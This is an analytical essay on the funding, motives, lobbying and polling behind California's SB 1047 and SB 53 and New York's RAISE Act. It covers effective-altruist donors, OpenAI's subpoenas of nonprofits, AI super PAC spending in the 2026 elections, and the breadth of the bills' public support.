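Much of the argument over the bills was about the people behind them. Opponents said that effective-altruist donors were paying for the campaign, that Dan Hendrycks could profit from SB 1047, and that large AI companies wanted such laws to keep competitors out. Supporters answered that the companies and investors fighting the bills had far more money at stake.

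### Effective-altruist money

In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the foundation's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the foundation also has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

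The $10 million is a poor measure of what donors spent on SB 1047. It went to the center, a research charity that can spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying, but the bill's sponsor was the center's separate Action Fund. Pirate Wires did not report how much money the fund had or where that money came from.

It also gave no figures for the bill's other two sponsors. Nonprofits can keep donors' names out of their public tax returns, so outsiders often learn about a grant only if the donor announces it. Astral Codex Ten, whose author belongs to the AI-safety movement, joked that Economic Security California Action "isn't part of our conspiracy" and described it as an ordinary progressive nonprofit. Secure AI Project, which joined for SB 53, is more clearly connected to the movement through Nick Beckstead's past work in grantmaking, but that doesn't show who funds it.

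A full list of grants would not show that a donor influenced a bill, because donors mostly give to groups that already agree with them. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists likewise mostly help legislators who already share their views. Better evidence would be a clause that a sponsor added or dropped because a donor asked, but Pirate Wires didn't point to one.

The money still mattered because it helped determine which views had lawyers and researchers working for them. Many people who worry about AI have no foundation funding them. Critics can reasonably complain that a few rich donors can give one set of concerns an early advantage in the legislature, but the complaint applies at least as well to the venture capitalists on the other side.

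### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Pirate Wires made a more specific charge against Hendrycks, arguing that SB 1047 would create a market for the services of Gray Swan, an AI-safety company he had co-founded, and that the company might end up setting the standards by which others judged models safe. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024 with two products, Shade and Cygnet, while the bill was before the Assembly and two weeks after Hendrycks had testified for it. The company already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government.

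Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm such as PwC carries out. He said an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any such work. Pirate Wires countered that having no plans to sell audits was different from promising not to, and that Gray Swan's website called him "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

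Hendrycks had the stronger argument about audits. An Assembly committee added them to the bill late, so they are weak evidence that he designed it to enrich himself.

Pirate Wires argued more convincingly that an auditor would need data about how a model behaves, and that a tool like Shade could supply it. The bill had required developers to assess their models since its first version. Hendrycks therefore had a conflict of interest, because his company might have made money if his campaign had succeeded. It is hard to say how much, because the bill would have covered only a few developers and the largest already tested their own models.

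Hendrycks then gave up his stake in the company he had founded. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, wrote that he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after critics tried to use it against his lobbying, though shares in a new startup are hard to value. Giving them away can't show why he founded the company, but someone mainly after money could have left the campaign and kept the shares.

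Astral Codex Ten also mentioned that Hendrycks was a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and gave him much of the credit for Musk's endorsement of SB 1047. His connection to xAI got less attention than his connection to Gray Swan, although xAI was the kind of developer the bill was meant to regulate.

### Whether the bills served large AI companies

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator criticized SB 1047 as something like regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. They presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" and the bill as a way for the market leaders to shut out smaller rivals.

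In the summer of 2024, Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported SB 1047. IBM opposed it, Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, and Meta had "concerns". Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against the bill or members of trade groups that were, though a company doesn't always share its trade group's position. Transformer noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI. Both firms would therefore have gained if the bill had really protected the market leaders.

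By the end of the campaign, xAI supported SB 1047 and Anthropic leaned toward it, while OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it. Astral Codex Ten argued that this proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". The split is at least strong evidence that the three opponents expected the bill to hurt them more than it would hurt their rivals.

When regulation protects large companies, it usually does so through fixed costs. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a compliance department that could ruin a startup. SB 1047 mostly avoided this problem by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill could more plausibly have helped some large companies by discouraging open models. If the risk of liability had stopped Meta and others from publishing their best models, startups that build on those models would have had to buy access from companies like OpenAI,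 even if the bill did not regulate the startups themselves. OpenAI evidently did not think this benefit outweighed the bill's drawbacks.

In October 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming startups. Sacks had more evidence for the charge than SB 1047's critics had when they made it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and the law resembled proposals the company had made a year earlier. The law also required what Anthropic was already doing, so a competitor with weaker practices would have had to spend more to comply.

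The argument about startups was much less convincing, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If competition would otherwise lead companies to cut back on safety, as Anthropic had argued, a law that prevents this serves both Anthropic and the public, so the company's interest is no reason to reject it.

Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Anthropic's support for state laws had provoked the industry's later spending on elections. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" without that support.

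### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had a theory about who was behind its critics and used the courts to investigate it. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit business. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments.

In early August 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

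The subpoena made nine requests for documents, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Six of them concerned Musk, Meta and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the Future of Life Institute (another AI-safety nonprofit), or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further:

- Records showing all of Encode's funders, with the amounts and dates of their gifts.
- All documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, and any possible changes to them.
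- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they had anything to do with Musk.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe them in detail. On 10 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request for messages with former employees was especially awkward because SB 53 was partly meant to protect people who report on AI companies.

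Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the same day. He wrote that a safety group's decision to side with Musk without fully disclosing its funding "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation. He said that deputies often deliver legal papers as part-time work and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange delivery. He also said that lawyers normally start with broad wording, like the request for everything about SB 53, and then negotiate it down.

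This explanation is partly reasonable, since Musk was trying to damage OpenAI and the company could fairly ask whether he was paying for other attacks on it. But Kwon also said the subpoena was not about SB 53, while writing in the same post that OpenAI had long wanted to know who was funding Encode's work on the bill.

Kwon also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to bring it into line with other standards. In those comments, according to Goldman, OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the law's main requirements.

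OpenAI also subpoenaed three nonprofits that had nothing to do with SB 53: the campaign group Eko, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, received a second subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. He said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish".

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that none of these three groups had filed a brief in the Musk case. He added that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing a brief. All four groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had worked on one of those campaigns, so he was not neutral, but the pattern he described suggests that OpenAI cared more about the restructuring than about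 SB 53, and that Calvin's account of the motive is somewhat too narrow.

The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered similar cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He suggested a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon made that harder to believe by defending the requests instead of apologizing for them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

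Encode objected to the subpoenas and told OpenAI it would not hand over any documents. Calvin said the company never replied. In October Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed, and offered no proof of a link between Encode and Musk. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they made a group with three full-time employees deal with the lawyers of one of the world's most valuable companies in the last weeks of the legislative session. Calvin called it the most stressful time of his professional life.

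### Lobbying against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Andreessen Horowitz ran the most visible campaign against SB 1047. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives, and hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*. The article, which is very critical of Andreessen Horowitz, traces how some of the firm's claims spread. Fei-Fei Li repeated the "kill switch" argument in Fortune. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House speaker, cited Li and a critical letter from members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI's letter of opposition then cited Pelosi and the other members.

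Li had also founded a startup, worth about $1 billion, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Her Fortune article didn't mention it, though readers would have wanted to know. Her conflict of interest was at least as large as Hendrycks's, though both may well have believed what they said.

Astral Codex Ten suspected that personal loyalty influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election, and apparently lobbied against the bill. This shows only that Conway could probably get the governor's attention. Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill, including opposition from several prominent Democrats in Congress.

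The exact amount either side spent on the fight over SB 1047 is unknown. California's lobbying reports give a company's total spending and list the bills it worked on, but they don't break that total down by bill, and a company the size of Google works on dozens of bills in a session.

Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting local people to speak up for the group's position. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times.

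Senator Andrew Gounardes said he had seen nothing so intense since social media companies fought one of his bills two years earlier. Alex Bores accused the bill's opponents of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". But the sums were tiny for the firms behind them, and small compared with what both sides soon spent on Bores.

### The campaign against Bores

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had built a huge fund to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish those who wanted regulation (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy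 the Midterms*). Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, had worked at Fairshake.

The network announced about $100 million at its launch. By June 2026 it had raised more than $75 million, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets, published by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Curi reported that Brockman later withdrew a second gift of the same size, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* lists Conway among the other donors.

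Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, was the first candidate that Leading the Future publicly opposed, according to The Tech Oversight Project. Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards, defended him. Its best-known backer is Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The condition on Anthropic's gift probably matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for one purpose can then spend more of its other funds on something else.

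By early June, Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 and OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was spending money to defeat him.

The table compares the two sides. The first row comes from Rogelberg, and the last comes from Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), which uses the Transformer tracker.

| Spending by AI super PACs | Against stricter regulation | For stricter regulation |
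|---|---|---|
| All 2026 races, up to late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| The Bores primary | About $8 million | $13–19 million |
| All 2026 races, up to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Estimates of spending in support of Bores vary mainly because the sources count different groups. Rogelberg's $19 million includes every super PAC that favored AI safety, such as one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Sledge counts only the two main networks, for a combined $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million.

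Bores's allies outspent his opponents, perhaps by more than two to one, but he still lost. Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, helped by $10 million from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, so the defeat Leading the Future had sought for Bores still produced a nominee who supported the law. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

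Calvin claimed that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is possible, but Bores also had many millions of dollars of friendly advertising by then, and nobody can separate the two effects.

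Kovacevich suggested that the networks were really addressing other politicians, with Leading the Future trying to show that it would attack legislators who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First that it would protect them. The threat did not frighten everyone. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressured to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race the day Bores lost.

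### The November midterms

The AI super PACs became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections. Leading the Future put most of its remaining effort into safe seats, where it could support likely winners and take some credit.

Fairshake's results show why a win rate is a poor measure of the effect of this kind of spending. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

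Leading the Future lost the close races it entered. It spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls this the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts two more losses, in Montana and North Carolina. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent and said it was preparing for 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

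Hashim writes that the safety groups "won big". One of their victories was Scott Wiener's election to Pelosi's old seat in Congress, with Public First's support. Many of Leading the Future's backers despised him because of SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

But party explains most of these results better than AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and Gage found that its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans. Hashim himself thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. He argues that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, which could make a strong federal law easier to pass.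 That seems plausible, because fear of a super PAC depends more on its reputation than on how many votes it changed.

In Sacramento and Albany, it was roughly true that a few small nonprofits faced a rich industry, since their opponents included some of the largest companies in the world. But in the 2026 federal elections, the side that wanted stricter rules spent about 60% more than the other side. Not all of that was AI-safety money, since Guardrails Alliance also drew on teachers' unions and Tomorrow Together was led by Democratic campaign veterans. But some of it came from people who share the sponsors' background. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective-altruist community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared that Leading the Future would scare politicians into silence.

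Much of the money on both sides came from the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on political money, calculates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. It treats them all as parts of the same effort and argues that such spending drowns out everyone else, a criticism that doesn't depend on which side is right about AI.

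### When a motive matters

A bill has the same effects whoever paid for the campaign behind it. An incident-reporting rule that would prevent disasters at a reasonable cost would do so even if its sponsor hoped to get rich from it, and a sincere sponsor can write a bad law. SB 1047's definitions and duties are therefore better evidence of whether it was a good bill than Open Philanthropy's grants are.

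Motives help in deciding whom to believe when claims are hard to check. Many of the claims in this fight were easy to check. Anyone could read the bill and see whether it would jail developers for honest mistakes, or what its auditors would do, so it hardly mattered that Y Combinator had investments to protect or that Hendrycks had a company. But legislators had to rely on experts to know how much a safety test costs or whether a model could help someone make a virus. It was fair to ask what those experts stood to gain, which is why conflicts of interest should be public even when they are harmless.

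By the same reasoning, people who speak against their own interests deserve extra weight. Achiam criticized his employer, and OpenAI employees donated to a candidate whom the company's president was trying to defeat. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to judge, because the law restricted Anthropic but restricted some of its competitors more.

Motives also matter when a law leaves decisions for later. SB 1047 would have let a state agency write binding rules for auditors, and a company that sold testing tools would have had a strong interest in those rules. In New York, the new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Companies and advocacy groups will both have a chance to influence its choices, probably with much less press coverage than the bill received.

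## Whether the sponsors spoke for a wider public

A group can put its own priorities ahead of everyone else's even if its motives are honest and it has nothing to gain. Some opponents of SB 1047, including Democrats in Congress who wanted more AI regulation in general, made this complaint in 2024. They thought the bill focused on disasters that might never happen while AI was already harming people. The sponsors replied that California could deal with both, and that most voters agreed with them.

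### Present harms

Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Scott Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the risks SB 1047 addressed were hypothetical and that the bill largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Ro Khanna said he had been pushing for rules to protect workers and address misinformation, deepfakes and growing inequality (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The two then joined six colleagues in a letter to Newsom that made much the same criticism (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024).

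Lofgren was right about what the bill left out. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, answering the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*, agreed that it did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation. But most laws deal with one problem and leave others alone. The omission counts against SB 1047 only if the bill made those other harms harder to deal with, and that argument needs three premises:

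1. Legislators, advocates and the public can give AI only so much attention.
2. SB 1047 took attention that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. Laws against those harms were fewer or weaker as a result.

It is hard to show that SB 1047 diverted attention from AI's present harms, although attention is limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a more general argument, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts from the harm AI does today. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the spending then made people worry about where AI was going. It accepts, though, that technology executives can distract from present harms when they fight regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

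Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* answered the complaint by telling Lofgren that Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large bill, while California's legislature usually considers them one at a time. Legislators had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine that he supported, on subjects including deepfakes in election advertising, sexual deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and discrimination by automated decision tools. Gandhi called the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy" and cited Encode's work on deepfake pornography and civil liberties.

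Wiener added that a number of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills. That is a fair reply to an industry that used Lofgren's argument, though not to Lofgren herself, who wanted such laws. The trade group NetChoice came close to refuting the argument when its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical" while acknowledging that the legislature had advanced a number of other AI bills.

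### What happened to the other bills

The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that California passed more than 40 AI bills in 2024, on subjects from election misinformation to AI-generated child pornography. According to Fortune (2024), Newsom said he had signed 17 of them in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047. Even if SB 1047 crowded out some work on present harms, many bills addressing those harms still passed.

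The bill most likely to have been harmed by SB 1047 was AB 2930, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on discrimination by automated decision tools, which was on Wiener's list. According to the trade group CCIA, the Senate Appropriations Committee limited the bill to employment decisions without Bauer-Kahan's knowledge, and she withdrew it. SB 1047 passed that summer despite similarly strong opposition. Legislators may have been willing to defy the industry on only one big AI bill and chosen Wiener's. But AB 2930 might have failed anyway, since an earlier version met the same resistance in 2023, before SB 1047 existed.

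SB 1047 may even have helped some of the other bills. Astral Codex Ten suspected that Newsom signed several less important bills so that he would look strong on AI when he vetoed SB 1047. A person in touch with the bill's celebrity supporters told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them" by signing, with great fanfare, two bills to protect actors. This explanation is guesswork about the governor's motives, as is the claim that SB 1047 crowded out other bills.

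There is better evidence on whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Those who saw such warnings became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People were more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

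*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the result provides little evidence about institutions, because funders, experts and regulators could neglect present harms even if ordinary people don't. The worry is reasonable, but the record of California's 2024 session gives it little support.

### The polls

Support for SB 1047 in polls ranged from 28% to 78%, depending largely on who wrote the question. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a Bold Decision poll, which Rosenblatt (2024) described in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Economic Security Project Action, the national organization behind one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

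The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for policies against catastrophic AI risk, ran several polls of its own, including the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). It then worked with Dean Ball on the poll reported in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The New York figure comes from Shelter's *NEW POLL* (2025).

| Who was behind it | Date | Sample | What the question contained | Support | Oppose |
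|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | May 2024 | 800 likely California voters | Safety duties, with no opposing argument | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | July 2024 | California voters | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce | August 2024 | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines and lost jobs, with no supporting argument | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | September 2024 | 1,136 registered US voters | Nearly the same as the Action Fund's | 78% | 12% |
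| AIPI and Ball | September 2024 | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
| Not given (RAISE Act) | May 2025 | 1,002 registered New York voters | Not given | 84% | 8% |

The Action Fund told voters in its poll that companies would have to test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. That description is hard to object to, and the question gave no reasons to oppose it. YouGov used almost the same words in its national poll. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presented the result as consistent with the earlier poll, but the agreement mostly shows that people across the country react to this description as Californians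 do.

The 80% in that headline comes from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign the bill, that had no "not sure" option. The favorable share was two points higher than on the first question, and the unfavorable share was eight points higher. Most of the undecided voters apparently chose "reject" when they had to pick.

The Chamber's poll was much more slanted. Before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told voters that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then said in the question that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought the bill would drive companies away. The claim about startups was misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold. The question also mentioned a new state regulator, which was in the bill until three days after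 the poll ended.

A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill. Wiener told the magazine that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even with this wording, opposition fell short of a majority.

The poll by AIPI and Ball is the most trustworthy of the six, because a critic of the bill helped write it. It described the safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' argument about harm to open-source AI and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Overall support was 62%, with 53% among Republicans. AIPI's own polls found between 59% and 70% support, so the institute's advocacy doesn't seem to have distorted those results very much.

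The supporters' lead was smaller in later questions in the same poll. After voters heard more arguments, including a version of Lofgren's complaint, that the state should concentrate on current harms, 54% still agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After they heard which politicians, newspapers and companies were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. These questions asked which side people agreed with, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first.

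The New York poll's figure of 84% warrants caution. Shelter runs the firm that conducted the poll, has long worked for the campaign committee of the state's Assembly Democrats, and published the result as sponsored content. His article describes the RAISE Act in terms very close to those of the Action Fund's question, mentioning tests before release, reasonable safeguards and the Attorney General. If the firm described the bill to voters that way, one would expect a figure around 80%.

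The results also depended on which answers were offered. When voters in the Chamber's poll were asked whether the federal government or the states should handle AI safety, 51% chose the federal government and 25% chose the states. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress did nothing, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal rules. In a 2025 national poll of 1,022 voters, reported in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, 73% wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate AI. Voters evidently had no fixed view on which level of government should be responsible, although the Chamber's poll seemed to show one.

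More recent polling has similar problems. In May 2026, Public Policy Polling surveyed the California district of Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the federal bill to suspend state AI laws. Tech Oversight Project, which was campaigning against his bill, reported in *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) that 56% opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. The result is notable in a district that elects a Republican, but "weaken" is a loaded word, and a voter who had never heard of SB 53 might well object to weakening a safety law.

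### What such polls can establish

Most people taking these polls probably knew little about the bills, so they were mainly reacting to a paragraph they had just read. A paragraph can change minds even on a familiar subject. Wolffe reported in *Voter ID will be on the November ballot* that support for a California measure requiring voters to show identification fell from 56% to 39% after a pollster explained who was for and against it.

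The sponsors therefore overstated public support for the bill. Gandhi told members of Congress that 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047, when those voters had supported a favorable summary of it. On the day of the veto, the three sponsors went further and listed "77% of California voters" as members of their coalition in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

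Voters in the polls liked the idea of mandatory safety measures for powerful AI, and most still did after hearing the main objections presented fairly. That is good evidence against the claim that a small group was forcing the bill on an unwilling public. But nobody asked these voters to rank the bill against issues like housing or crime, and their answers don't show that they expected a catastrophe soon.

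### Actors, unions and parents

The sponsors' list of organizations supporting SB 1047 included the Service Employees International Union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labor federation, the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation, the parents' group ParentsTogether and several AI startups. More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also supported the bill.

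These groups backed SB 1047 for very different reasons. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) published three of the letters to Newsom. SAG-AFTRA described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its own experience was with deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. NOW argued that an AI disaster would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women, and its president saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, came closest to the safety groups' fears, warning of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI".

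In New York, more than 150 parents signed a letter urging Governor Kathy Hochul to support the RAISE Act, which The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether organized. In an earlier letter, a coalition argued that the state had let social media harm children for over a decade and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Wayne Spence, the president of a state employees' union, and Alex Bores also wrote an article supporting the act, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (2025). SB 53 had support from unions and from the Little Hoover Commission, an independent California oversight body, according to Johnson in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

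Ball thought the actors' support for SB 1047 was a bad sign. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that Encode recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it. In his view, they disliked AI and would back anything that "hurts AI". He considered the AI-safety movement basically friendly to technology, and warned that an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation would turn the movement against AI in general.

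He had some evidence. The comedian Adam Conover, in a video supporting the bill, called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing". Astral Codex Ten, which was on the other side, conceded that SAG-AFTRA's letter made the union sound willing to support almost any bill against AI.

But Conover added that the industry's billionaires were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them. A person can believe that, and support most of SB 1047, without expecting an uprising. In a later letter, more than 125 Hollywood figures said the bill was "not about protecting artists" and cited the AI employees' warnings. According to The Verge, SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill that didn't directly concern its industry.

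Ball's description also doesn't fit the startups or the employees of AI companies, who had chosen to build the technology. The coalition was a little less broad than it looked, because some of the celebrities already belonged to the movement. Astral Codex Ten describes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the bill's most visible supporters, as a longtime effective altruist.

Gandhi answered critics that society needs protection from both present and future harms, which would make unions and opponents of deepfakes natural allies. Astral Codex Ten gave a more tactical defense, arguing that political allies don't have to agree on everything. It said the bill's supporters had already weakened SB 1047 to satisfy people like Ball and got nothing for it, and that if the technology industry would not accept a moderate bill, supporters had little reason to turn down help from the left.

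### Support for different reasons

The coalition's membership is partial evidence against the charge that SB 1047 was a fringe bill. It included people who didn't share the Center for AI Safety's fear of extinction but who read the bill, or a description of it, and supported it for their own reasons. This suggests that the bill's appeal didn't depend on that fear.

Their support counts for more when their reasons relate to the bill. NOW's argument does, because it concerns who would suffer in a disaster that the bill aimed to prevent. The comparison with social media is also relevant, because the parents' main point was that legislators should act before a technology does its damage, and the bills rest on the same assumption. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would, however, have done little about what chatbots say to children. SAG-AFTRA's complaint about stolen likenesses is the weakest reason,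 since SB 1047 would not have stopped deepfakes.

The bill's opponents had equally mixed motives. Lofgren wanted more regulation of present harms and the Chamber of Commerce wanted less regulation by California, but both asked for the bill's defeat. Any criticism of the supporters' alliance for its mixed motives would also apply to the opponents' alliance.

None of this shows that the wider public shared the sponsors' priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children mobilized them most. Existential risk mobilized people least in every demographic group. On their own, most of these people would probably have asked their legislators for a different bill first. The AI-safety groups had unusual influence over which AI problem California addressed in SB 1047, and they then found many people willing to support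 a solution.
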